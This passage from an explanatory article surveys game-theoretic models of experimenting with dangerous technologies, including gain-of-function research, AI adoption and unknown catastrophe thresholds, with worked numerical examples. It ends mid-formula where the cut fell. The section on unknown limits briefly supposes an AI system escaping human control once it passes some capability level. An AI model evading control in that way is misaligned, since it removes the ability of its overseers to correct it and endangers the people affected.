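# Strategic experimentation with technologies that carry catastrophic risks

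## The problem, and the games that describe it

Strategic experimentation is the part of game theory that studies players who learn about something uncertain from their own use of it and from one another's. Its models fit a laboratory deciding whether to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily. According to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, scientists run such gain-of-function experiments to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay critical of this work, Wain-Hobson (2026) gives the example of Fouchier and Kawaoka's bird flu experiments, which he says turned the virus into a new human pathogen. The laboratory that runs such an experiment gets the result, but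 if the altered virus escapes, everyone suffers the pandemic, including laboratories that declined to run the experiment.

It can be a mistake either to allow dangerous research or to stop it. The United States Government (2026), in a policy dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that it defines as dangerous gain-of-function work. Borderline projects can still get funding if an independent body reads a full assessment of their risks and benefits and finds that they fall outside the definition. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) responded that the policy defines the forbidden categories broadly, and that stopping this research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The policy leaves research in privately funded laboratories to a later working group, so these laboratories still have to weigh for themselves the risk of an accident against the loss of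 what the research could teach.

Game theorists model this kind of choice as one between a risky technology, whose benefit to the user everyone knows, and a safe option, which may be an older technology or doing without. The risky technology is either harmless or dangerous. This state never changes, and nobody knows it at the start. In each period every player chooses between the technology and the safe option, and all players see what the others chose and what came of it. For the laboratory, the unknown state might be whether its containment can hold the altered strain. The simplest models leave out the fact that a real laboratory also learns from near misses, and that a vaccine helps people who took no part in the work.

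The assumption that players see each other's results is strong, and it greatly simplifies the analysis. In their survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out that players who start with the same opinion and see the same events always hold the same opinion afterwards, so one number can summarize what they all know. This no longer holds when players see each other's choices but not the outcomes, a problem they described as largely unsolved. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies a version of this problem in which a player may keep using the technology just to persuade a rival that the results so far have been good.

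### A running example

Suppose the risky technology gives its user a benefit, usually written s, of 0.2 in each period of use, while the safe option gives 0. An accident, meaning a catastrophe caused by the technology, does damage of 1 to each player. The accident chance per period of use is λ = 0.5 if the technology is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The set-up follows Pitsuwan (2022), *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, and the numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

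The units do not matter, so a benefit of 20 million against damage of 100 million gives the same problem as 0.2 against 1. The safe option can also have a payoff of its own, as long as s measures the technology's extra benefit over it. But λ must exceed s. A player who knew the technology was dangerous would then expect to lose 0.5 and gain 0.2 from each use, and would stop using it. Everybody therefore switches to the safe option for good after an accident.

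The model makes two important simplifications. First, the damage from a catastrophe lasts only one period, whereas an irreversible catastrophe would lower each player's payoff by 1 in every period from then on. Second, the chance of an accident stays constant, although Pitsuwan notes that it could fall as society learns to handle a powerful technology, or rise as errors accumulate and hostile users appear. The model is too simple to yield figures for policy, and Pitsuwan disclaims any such use, but it can show the direction of each force's effect.

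### What accident-free use teaches

Players begin with a belief p, the probability they assign to the technology being dangerous. A lower p means they are more optimistic. Here p starts at 0.40.

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the next belief. It is easiest to follow by counting. Imagine 1,000 technologies that all look alike, of which 400 are dangerous and 600 harmless. Somebody uses each of them once. Half of the dangerous ones, 200, cause an accident and reveal themselves. Of the 800 that remain, 200 are dangerous, so a technology that has come through its first use is dangerous with probability 200/800, or 0.25. A further round of use exposes another 100 and leaves 100 dangerous technologies among 700. In symbols, the belief after an accident-free use is

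p′ = p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance that the technology is dangerous but caused no accident. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the technology is harmless.

| Accident-free uses so far | Technologies left, of 1,000 | Dangerous among them | Belief p | Chance of an accident at the next use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
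| 2 | 700 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 650 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

An accident at any point sends the belief to 1, because a harmless technology never causes one.

Economists call this pattern "no news is good news". Every quiet period of use makes players more optimistic, in steps that shrink as their belief that the technology is dangerous nears zero, while bad news arrives all at once and is conclusive. In many other learning models, the absence of news makes players more pessimistic, as when a firm searching for a new drug goes another period without a breakthrough. Hörner and Skrzypacz call the first kind bad-news models and the second kind good-news models, and show that players behave differently in them, so results about research races or drug discovery can't be applied to dangerous technologies by simply changing the sign.

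Accident-free use lowers players' belief that the technology is dangerous, but it does not make the technology safer. If the technology is dangerous, the fourth use is exactly as likely to cause an accident as the first. Before they begin, players cannot expect use to lower their belief on average. A belief of 0.40 has a 0.8 chance of falling to 0.25 and a 0.2 chance of rising to 1, so its expected value is still 0.40. Players learn nothing from a period in which nobody uses the technology, because no accident could have happened. If nobody ever uses it, the belief never changes, even if the technology is harmless.

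### The two-armed bandit and the weight of the future

The standard model of learning by use is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with two arms. One pays a known amount, and the other pays an unknown amount that the gambler can learn about only by pulling it. Bergemann and Välimäki (2008), in *Bandit Problems*, describe a trade-off between exploration, trying an arm to learn what it is worth, and exploitation, playing the arm that seems best now. Here, the known arm is the safe option and the unknown arm is the risky technology. Experimentation means using the risky technology while its state is still unknown, which brings a gain or loss today and also yields information.

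In the running example, the two motives favor different options at a belief of 0.45. The expected damage to the user in the current period is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, slightly more than the benefit of 0.2, so a player interested only in exploitation stays with the safe option. But if the use passes without an accident, the belief drops to 0.29, and the next use then has an expected gain of about 0.05. Whether the first small loss is worth accepting depends on how much the player cares about later periods.

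The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives today to a payoff one period later. A more patient player has a higher δ. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 0.2 counts as 0.18 now if it arrives next period and as 0.07 if it arrives in ten periods. A harmless technology that yields 0.2 in every period for ever, starting now, is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 with δ = 0.9, but only 0.4 with δ = 0.5. Future losses are discounted in the same way, so damage of 1 in every period for ever counts as a loss of 10 with δ = 0.9 and 2 with δ = 0.5.

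A player who did not discount the future would weigh every period equally, and these sums would grow without limit. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, avoid this by adding up how far players fall short of what they would expect to earn with full information. They also have to assume that a little free information arrives whatever the players do, since otherwise the shortfall could grow without limit too. That would be a strong assumption for catastrophic technologies.

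### How one player's use reaches the others

Now suppose there are two laboratories, A and B, and A uses the technology at a belief of 0.40. A gains 0.2 and expects damage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it breaks even over this one period. B gains nothing and expects the same damage of 0.2, which A has no selfish reason to take into account. Economists call this a payoff externality. A plainer name is shared loss, meaning damage that falls on all players, whoever caused it.

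B also learns from A's decision to use the technology. If no accident follows, B's belief falls to 0.25 along with A's, and B's only burden from the test is the risk that A imposed on it. If there is an accident, B learns never to use the technology. Information spillover, which economists call an informational externality, is what other players learn from one player's use of the technology without using it themselves.

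Each can occur without the other. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give an example with spillover alone. Aircraft makers had begun to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Airbus learned from Boeing's trouble without, in the model at least, bearing any of the loss. A pandemic would have provided the same kind of information but harmed everyone.

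To judge the players' choices, theorists compare them with those of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts every player's present and future gains and losses. When A uses the technology at a belief of 0.40, the planner counts A's benefit of 0.2 against expected damage of 0.4 to the two laboratories together, a net loss of 0.2 for the period. With ten laboratories, the expected damage is 2 and the net loss is 1.8. The planner also counts the value of the information to both laboratories over all later periods. If the technology proves harmless, each laboratory can use it forever, which is worth 2 to each when δ = 0.9. The planner therefore has more reason than A both to fear the use and to want the information, and it is not obvious in advance which consideration outweighs the other.

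Players over-use the technology when they use it at beliefs where the planner would not, and under-use it when they leave it alone at beliefs where the planner would use it. Both are failures by the planner's standard, but only over-use can end in a visible disaster. Under-use can mean that nobody ever discovers that a harmless technology is harmless.

The planner is a contestable benchmark. Pitsuwan's planner adds up payoffs across people and discounts those of later generations, so a reader who objects to that discounting will draw the line between over-use and under-use elsewhere.

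### Two definitions of equilibrium

Without a planner, each player does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A strategy here is a plan for every situation the player could face, including ones that never arise.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history of play. Requiring this after any history rules out empty threats. Suppose laboratory B tells laboratory A that if A's experiment causes an accident, B will run the experiment too, and A will bear the second disaster as well as the first. If A believes this, it may hold back. B then never has to carry out the threat, and neither seems to gain by changing its plan. But after an accident, everybody would know that the technology is dangerous,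 and using it would bring B a benefit of 0.2 and expected damage of 0.5. B would gain by breaking its word, so its threat cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Subgame perfection still allows players to act on everything they remember, including who did what. For example, a player may follow the rule "hold back as long as A has held back, but once A has used the technology, use it in every period until there is an accident". A Markov strategy may depend only on the current state, which in these games is the belief p. One example is "use the technology whenever p is at most 0.40", where 0.40 is the cut-off belief, the highest p at which the player still uses the technology. A player who follows this strategy acts the same way at a belief of 0.25 whether A or B ran the test that brought the belief down. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every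 player uses a Markov strategy, so no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that depends on who did what.

Theorists favour the Markov version because it is simpler and rules out elaborate schemes of reward and punishment, but real laboratories and governments may not ignore who did what. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) re-examines well-known bandit games without the Markov restriction and finds that one of their most celebrated conclusions depends on it.

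### Where the models come from

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* credits Rothschild (1974) with bringing the single-player bandit problem into economics. Bolton and Harris introduced the multiplayer games in 1999, and Keller, Rady and Cripps made them more tractable in 2005. In both versions, players affect one another only through information. Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* replaced the good news of the 2005 model with damaging failures. This brought the games close to the problem of dangerous technologies, although each failure still harms only the player whose machine fails.

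A separate line of work grew out of the economics of climate change and other lasting or irreversible damage. According to Pitsuwan's review, consumption today typically causes damage tomorrow in these models, and the problem is to find the best balance between the two. When the models include learning, it may be passive, as in Gerlagh and Liski (2018), where society grows more confident with every period that passes without a catastrophe, whatever it does. Liski and Salanié (2020) and Guillouet and Martimort (2020) added active experimentation, with damage that starts once accumulated use passes an unknown limit. Neither paper has multiple players with different interests, though in the second a decision-maker's interests conflict with those of its later self. Pitsuwan (2022), motivated partly by gain-of-function research and artificial intelligence, combined the two lines of work in a bandit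 game played by successive generations, in which an accident hurts everyone alive. In some equilibria of that game, self-interested players use the technology more than the planner would choose, and in others they delay and use it less.

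## When a single decision-maker should try a dangerous technology

Suppose first that there is only one user, who lives forever, bears the whole loss from any accident and stops using the technology after the first one. Nobody else can test it for this user, so the decision depends only on how dangerous the user believes the technology is and how much weight the user gives the future.

### What the chance to stop is worth

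The user's only choice is between never using the technology and using it until the first accident. A user who abstains today learns nothing, so they face the same choice tomorrow and abstain again. A user who thinks the technology is worth trying, and has no accident, becomes more optimistic and continues.

If the technology is harmless, using it for ever is worth s/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ = 0.9. If it is dangerous, the first use has an expected payoff of s − λ, or −0.3. With probability 1 − λ there is no accident, and the user enters the next period in the same position as before. Let L be the value of the plan when the technology is dangerous. Then

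L = (s − λ) + δ(1 − λ)L, so L = −(λ − s)/(1 − δ + δλ).

With δ = 0.9, L is −0.3/0.55, or about −0.55. The user weights the two values by its belief and starts if (1 − p)s/(1 − δ) + pL is at least zero. The cut-off belief is the p at which this sum is exactly zero:

p* = (s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 1 − δ).

Pitsuwan gives the same formula for the best policy in a version of the model where an accident hurts only the user. In the running example, p* is 0.40 at δ = 0, 0.50 at δ = 0.5 and 0.79 at δ = 0.9. The value at δ = 0 is the short-run cut-off, s/λ, where the period's benefit equals its expected damage.

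The cut-off rises above 0.40 only because the user can stop. A user who had to decide once and for all, and to keep using the technology even after accidents, would have the same expected payoff, s − pλ, in every period. Its cut-off would therefore be 0.40 however patient it was. At a belief of 0.60 and with δ = 0.9, this user would expect to lose 1 in total by starting. A user who can stop expects to gain 0.47, because a dangerous technology usually causes its first accident within two periods, and the user then stops. The difference of 1.47 is an option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information.

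Short-lived users do not gain this value. Pitsuwan shows that if each generation decides for itself and bears only its own losses, every generation uses the cut-off of 0.40, because none will make an unprofitable trial when only its successors would benefit from the knowledge.

The chance to stop is also worth little when warnings come slowly. Suppose accidents become rarer but more damaging, so that the expected damage from one use of a dangerous technology stays at 0.5. The formula still applies, because only the ratio of benefit to damage matters. With δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.49 if an accident has a chance of 0.05 and does damage of 10, but 0.41 if the chance is 0.005 and the damage is 100. In the second case, the first accident takes 200 uses on average, and a user with δ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to what happens after that. For rare and very large catastrophes, even a fairly patient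 user therefore has hardly more reason to experiment than one who considers only the current period.

### When the damage lasts

So far the damage has lasted a single period. If the catastrophe is irreversible, its total cost to the user is 1/(1 − δ). Pitsuwan's formula for irreversible damage applies to a loss that falls on two generations at once, and its denominator ends in 2. For one user the 2 becomes 1:

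p* = (s/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 1).

Pitsuwan does not state this single-user version, but it follows from the published formulas by arithmetic. Changing the loss from an accident from 1 to 1/(1 − δ) in the derivation above gives the same answer.

| Discount factor δ | Cut-off if the damage lasts one period | Cut-off if the damage lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
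| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Patience favours trying the technology when the damage is temporary and abstaining when it is permanent. In both cases, a more patient user gives more weight to the lasting benefits of a harmless technology, but when the damage is permanent, the user also gives more weight to the damage. At the starting belief of 0.40, a user with δ = 0.9 would try the technology if the damage were temporary but would never try it if the damage were permanent.

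Between these extremes, the cut-off depends on how long the damage lasts compared with how far ahead the user looks. Pitsuwan also gives a formula for damage that lasts a fixed number of periods, which can likewise be reduced to the case of one user. With δ = 0.9, damage lasting four periods gives a cut-off of 0.42, still above the short-run level, and damage lasting five gives 0.37. With δ = 0.99, the damage can last 36 periods before the cut-off drops below 0.40. For a very patient user, damage can therefore last a long time and still count as temporary, as long as it ends.

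### Accidents that leave nobody to learn from them

A catastrophe is terminal if it leaves nobody able to make decisions. Human extinction is terminal, but the permanent loss of a fishery is not, because people can still decide what to do next. The formula for irreversible damage also covers terminal catastrophes if the loss of 1 per period represents the full value that life with the safe option would have had.

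When a catastrophe would be terminal, a user gains nothing by learning from its own use of the technology. An accident leaves no later decisions to improve, and a period without one only makes the user more optimistic, so it continues as planned. A user committed to using the technology in every period, without looking at the results, would do equally well. With δ = 0.9, it would have the same cut-off, 0.19.

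If a catastrophe does permanent damage but the user survives, and each further accident would do as much permanent damage again, the cut-off is 0.19. It would be only 0.04 if the user could not stop using the technology.

In the terminal case, the user tries the technology at a belief of 0.18 even though the first use has a negative expected payoff. With δ = 0.9, permanent damage counts as a loss of 10, so the expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.18 × 0.5 × 10 = −0.70. The user accepts this expected loss in the hope of receiving the technology's benefit in all later periods, not to gain information. It would receive that benefit even if it never revised its belief.

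Experimentation therefore has an option value only if users can survive an accident, if near misses give a warning, or if research can teach them something without use. The example with temporary damage illustrates the first case. To illustrate the second, suppose that half of all uses of a dangerous technology go wrong, as before, but only one failure in five is terminal. The other four are near misses, which do no harm and happen only with dangerous technologies. With δ = 0.9, a user who stops after the first near miss has a cut-off of 0.58. A user who ignores near misses has a cut-off of 0.32, none of which comes from learning.

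This example's assumptions make near misses especially useful. If harmless technologies occasionally had them too, a near miss would strengthen the user's belief that the technology is dangerous without proving it, and the gain would be smaller. Near misses also help only users who recognize them and are willing to stop.

When a decision-maker cannot learn how dangerous a technology is from accidents or near misses in time, the only way left to learn is research before use. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the choice between using a technology that might end civilization and living without it, and gives the first nuclear weapon test as a precedent. Physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this by setting one off, so they relied on calculation.

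### Is survival biased evidence?

In the running example, every accident-free use makes players more optimistic. Some philosophers think this inference fails when an accident would have left nobody to make it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the histories that nobody could have lived to observe the "anthropic shadow". According to *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), they think a straightforward reading of the past will underestimate the chance of events that could have ended all life. For events that would certainly have done so, they think we should have no confidence in the historical record.

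The main example is supervolcanoes. Suppose there is a one-half chance of an eruption in each generation, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. Planets where life survives will mostly be those that happened to have few eruptions. Their inhabitants will find about one eruption per 11 generations in their past, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. On this argument, people who find that rate in their past should suspect that the danger is much greater than it looks.

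Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because it ignores how unlikely survival would have been. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each generation is one half on a million planets and 1 in 11 on another million. After 22 generations, about 2,800 of the low-risk planets should still have life and have had exactly two eruptions, but fewer than one of the high-risk planets should. Somebody who finds two eruptions in 22 generations is therefore far more likely to live on a low-risk planet. Survivors see too few eruptions, but their survival is also evidence of a low rate. These two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

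But the record looks suspect because survivors could never have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and would have existed even if life here had ended. She and a human geologist have the same facts about the Earth, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only she could have seen a different outcome.

Part of this reply is open to dispute, because some philosophers think people should adjust their belief in each hypothesis according to how many observers would exist if it were true, and fatal eruptions change that number. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such adjustments, but expects others to disagree. For the simple models of dangerous technology, Thomas's argument seems right, because it follows from Bayes' rule once survival is included in the evidence.

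The dispute matters most to newcomers, who can use the information from a first user's survival even though the first user had no use for it. Suppose a technology could cause a terminal catastrophe, and a reckless first user tried it once at a belief of 0.25 without an accident. A successor with δ = 0.9 who applies Bayes' rule now has a belief of 0.14, below the cut-off of 0.19, and continues to use the technology, while one who thinks survival is not evidence stays at 0.25 and stops.

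### The value of waiting

Research before use gives people a reason to wait. With a terminal catastrophe, δ = 0.9 and a belief of 0.40, a user who had to decide at once would abstain, since starting has an expected value of −2.29. Suppose that each period of research before use would expose half of the dangerous technologies still undetected, with delay as the only drawback. If four periods of research find nothing, the belief falls to 0.04. Waiting four periods, and then starting if nothing has turned up, is worth 0.64 today. A fifth period would reduce the danger further, but the loss from the extra delay would exactly offset the gain in safety.

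That 0.64 is also an option value. It comes from being able to start later, so it is a reason to wait, whereas the option value in the first example came from being able to stop and was a reason to begin.

Environmental economists worked out the second kind first. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) credits Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry with showing in 1974 that the prospect of better information is a reason to avoid irreversible steps. This holds even for a society that is indifferent to risk itself. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". The result seems to support the precautionary principle, which in the Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

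Gollier and colleagues found that the support is weaker than it looks. In their model, a society consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to how much of the substance has built up, so there is no sudden catastrophe. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the good is, and how much they learn doesn't depend on how much the society has consumed. Gollier and colleagues compare this society with one that starts from the same beliefs but expects to learn less, and work out which should consume less at the start.

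The prospect of learning affects early consumption in two opposite ways. A society that will know more later can adjust its later consumption to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to cut back now. But its later consumption will also depend on what scientists find, which makes its future more uncertain, and a cautious society prepares for uncertainty by cutting back early. The second effect outweighs the first only if the society's prudence is at least twice its risk aversion.

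If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, risk aversion is −v″/v′, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become better off. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people save when their future becomes more uncertain. For the utility functions that economists use most often, which have constant relative risk aversion, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is at most one. If it is exactly one, expected learning does not change early consumption unless irreversibility also has an effect.

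In Gollier and colleagues' numerical example, a society with relative risk aversion of 0.5 cuts its early consumption from 10 to 4 as the information it expects improves. If it also cannot remove any of the substance later, it cuts consumption to below 2. With risk aversion of 2 and no such constraint, it consumes more when it expects better information. Estimates of real people's risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe assets would require a value of about 30. If risk aversion is that high, expecting to learn more is a reason to use more of the substance now, at least if people can still remove it later.

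In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh it. That conclusion applies most directly to gradual pollution, where the question is how much of a technology to use. When the catastrophe is terminal and the choice is all-or-nothing, as in the research example above, even a user who is indifferent to risk has good reason to wait. In Pitsuwan's model, risk aversion makes the user still more cautious by lowering the technology's effective benefit.

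### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Whether the prospect of learning favours waiting depends mainly on where the knowledge comes from. It arrives with time in the model of Gollier and colleagues and in the example of research before use, but it comes only from use in the running example. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares the two cases directly. The harms it covers are misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cyber security, but not extinction.

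Gans imagines a planner who chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adoption brings a benefit of b per unit and, if AI is harmful, damage of d per unit, where d is greater than b. When learning comes from use, the chance of discovering the harm in time for the second period equals the level of adoption in the first, so only full adoption is certain to reveal it.

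If the planner can undo adoption, it should adopt fully whenever

p ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

and otherwise not at all. The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in this denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus. With b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.56. A planner who could not learn would stop at b/d, or 0.40. As in the running example, a pessimist may accept an expected loss in order to find out, although here there is only one later period in which to use the knowledge.

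Gans then supposes that adoption cannot be reversed, so the planner must keep at least the initial scale even after discovering harm. The best first step may then be partial adoption. With the same numbers and Gans's payoffs, full adoption is best only at beliefs up to 0.26. At 0.40, half-scale adoption is best, because it leaves some chance of discovering harm while half of the economy has not adopted the technology. A slightly more pessimistic planner still adopts on a limited scale.

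If laboratories discover the harm at the same rate whatever the planner does, nobody needs to adopt AI to learn. Gans contrasts this case with learning by use as follows, comparing both with a planner who learns nothing. "Optimistic" here means a belief below 0.40, and "pessimistic" means a belief above it.

| Source of knowledge | Effect on first-period adoption if it can be undone | Effect if it cannot be undone |
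|---|---|---|
| Use | More adoption | Less for an optimistic planner, possibly more for a pessimistic one |
| Waiting | None | Less for an optimistic planner, none for a pessimistic one |

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make a case for delay. Gans traces it to their assumption that knowledge arrives with time, and shows that the advice can change when knowledge comes from use. Which assumption fits depends on the technology. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everybody uses it.

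Investing in advance to limit the damage a technology could do reduces the expected harm from a trial, but it also makes the result less valuable, because there is less damage for the knowledge to prevent. Gans finds that when the planner learns from use and can undo adoption, this preparation weakens the reason to adopt early in order to learn.

A later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), proposes small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development, so that harms come to light while they can still be limited. This follows from the model, in which halving adoption halves the damage. Under that assumption, small trials make accidents survivable, which gives experimentation its option value. Small trials teach less if the danger begins only above some unknown level of use. They also help little when a single accident does the full damage. A laboratory that runs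 half as many experiments on a dangerous virus roughly halves the chance of a leak, but the pandemic that follows a leak is just as large.

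## When the danger lies beyond an unknown limit

So far we have assumed that the technology is either harmless or dangerous at every scale of use. Suppose instead that it is safe up to a certain scale and disastrous beyond it, and nobody knows where that limit is. The limit might be the largest catch a fish stock can sustain, the temperature at which an ice sheet begins to melt irreversibly, or the level of capability at which an AI system escapes human control.

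The limit doesn't move, so a scale that users have already reached without disaster remains safe. They learn nothing by staying there, so only an advance to an untried scale counts as an experiment.

### One user, then two

The following example is illustrative and does not come from a published model. The limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Income per period equals the scale of use, and crossing the limit immediately and permanently ends all income.

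A single user who goes to scale x and stays there earns x per period if the limit lies above x. The probability of that is 1 − x, so expected income is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. The user therefore goes to 1/2, accepting an even chance of ruin, and stays there if nothing happens. Going on to 0.6 would carry a 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 chance of crossing the limit, and the expected income of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 is less than the certain 0.5 from staying. Each success in the running example made the user more willing to continue, but here a success gives the user more to lose and leaves a smaller range in which the limit can lie.

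Now suppose two users, A and B, share the limit. Each earns an income equal to its own scale, but both earn nothing if their total exceeds the limit. If B chooses y, A's expected income from choosing x is x(1 − x − y), so A's best choice is (1 − y)/2. Each user's choice is the best response to the other's when both choose 1/3, for a total of 2/3. Their chance of survival is then 1/3, and their combined expected income is 0.22, compared with 0.25 at the planner's choice of 1/2. They over-use because the loss is shared and each counts only its own part. Ten users would reach a total of 10/11 and expect a combined income of 0.08.

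The outcome also depends on where the users start. Suppose they start at a total of s, which they know to be safe and share equally. If A advances by a small amount e, it gains e in income but has a chance of e/(1 − s) of crossing the limit and losing its share, s/2. Neither user advances if s/2 is at least 1 − s, that is, if s is at least 2/3. The planner would not advance from there either, so the outcome is efficient.

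When the safe total is between 1/2 and 2/3, the users advance although the planner would not. At a safe total of 0.60, for example, each user earns 0.30 for certain if neither advances. If B stays at 0.30, A can raise its expected income to 0.306 by moving to 0.35. But B has the same incentive, and when both advance to 1/3, each can expect only 0.278. When the safe total is below 1/2, the planner would also advance, but not as far as the users.

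### Why users test once or never

*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) analyses a more general game of this kind. The users share a resource that recovers fully each period unless their total use exceeds an unknown limit, after which it yields nothing. One example is a freshwater reservoir that salt water will spoil if the water table falls too far. Each period, the users divide the amount known to be safe equally, and each may take more. Unlike in the illustration, a user who crosses the limit still keeps what they took that period. If taking more does not cross the limit, all users share the larger safe amount equally from then on.

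Diekert shows that a single user advances at most once, in the first period, and that the same pattern is an equilibrium among several users. The argument rests on the assumption that the damage does not depend on how far users overshoot the limit. In the illustration, going from 0 to 1/4 and then to 1/2 succeeds with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as going to 1/2 in one step. A user who takes the first step safely still does not know how close the limit is, so splitting the advance makes it no safer and postpones the higher income. Waiting does not help either, because a user who stays put learns nothing.

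Caution can be an equilibrium because a user who takes too much destroys its own future share. This is easiest to see when everybody knows the limit. Suppose two users value each unit of a resource of size 1 equally. A user who respects the limit T receives T/2 in every period, while one who grabs everything the other leaves receives 1 − T/2 once. Respecting the limit is an equilibrium if

(T/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − T/2.

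With δ = 0.9, this holds for any limit of at least 0.18, but with δ = 0.5 the limit must be at least 0.67. When the condition holds, as the economist Scott Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Even then, the users may fail to coordinate. Immediate depletion is also an equilibrium, because a user who expects the other to take everything does best to do the same.

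When nobody knows the limit, Diekert finds a "cautious" equilibrium with at most one advance, provided the safe level is high enough. In his worked example, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each user's benefit is the square root of what they consume. The table applies his formulas to ten users with δ = 0.8.

| Total known to be safe | Planner's total | Planner's chance of crossing | Ten users' total | Their chance of crossing |
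|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Below a safe level of 0.2, immediate depletion is the only equilibrium, because the users have too little to protect and each prefers to take what it can. Between 0.2 and 0.64, the cautious equilibrium exists but still leads to over-use, and it is cautious only in the sense that disaster isn't certain. Above 0.64, users in the cautious equilibrium stay where they are, as the planner would want. Immediate depletion remains an equilibrium at every level, but Diekert finds that caution is fairly robust in this example. For a wide range of safe levels, a user does better by being cautious even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will take everything.

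Information spillover works against over-use, because a successful advance shows everybody that a higher level is safe. Diekert cannot rule out that this sometimes leads to too little experimentation. In his worked example it never does, and over-use grows with the number of users.

The result that users test only once is more fragile. If damage grows steeply enough with the overshoot, small steps become worthwhile because they limit how far a user can overshoot. In a version of the example with such damage, a single user with δ = 0.95 approaches its final level in several steps, while two competing users still make their whole advance at once. Users also move in steps if they cannot expand quickly. Diekert acknowledges that few real resources follow the pattern of one test followed by either collapse or steady use.

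### Catastrophes that strike after a delay

In the illustration, users who cross the limit find out immediately. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, drop this assumption. In their opening example, the Greenland ice sheet responds so slowly that nobody can yet tell whether warming passed the critical temperature in the 1970s or is still years from reaching it. With such a delay, a user can't be sure that a level is safe just because nothing has happened there.

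They summarize the danger from earlier advances as the "legacy of the past", the probability that users have already crossed the limit, given that no catastrophe has occurred yet. Suppose the single user in the illustration has just advanced from 0 to 1/2, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, has the same chance of striking each year and takes ten years on average. The legacy starts at 0.50, falls to 0.27 after ten years without a catastrophe and 0.12 after twenty, and takes about thirty to reach 0.05. Without the delay, it would drop to zero immediately.

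The legacy falls in the same way as the belief did in the running example, but there the user had to keep using the technology to learn anything. Here the earlier test is still running, so the user learns from each year without a catastrophe, even without increasing the scale. For the same reason, stopping does not remove the danger. A scale that users reached recently carries a larger legacy than one they reached long ago.

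What a user should do about the legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. In Liski and Salanié's model, the damage depends on the scale of use when the catastrophe strikes. They compare a skater who hears the first crack and can turn back towards the shore before the ice breaks. If retreat would help little, the user keeps advancing up to the scale at which

marginal benefit of a further advance = k/(k + r) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′].

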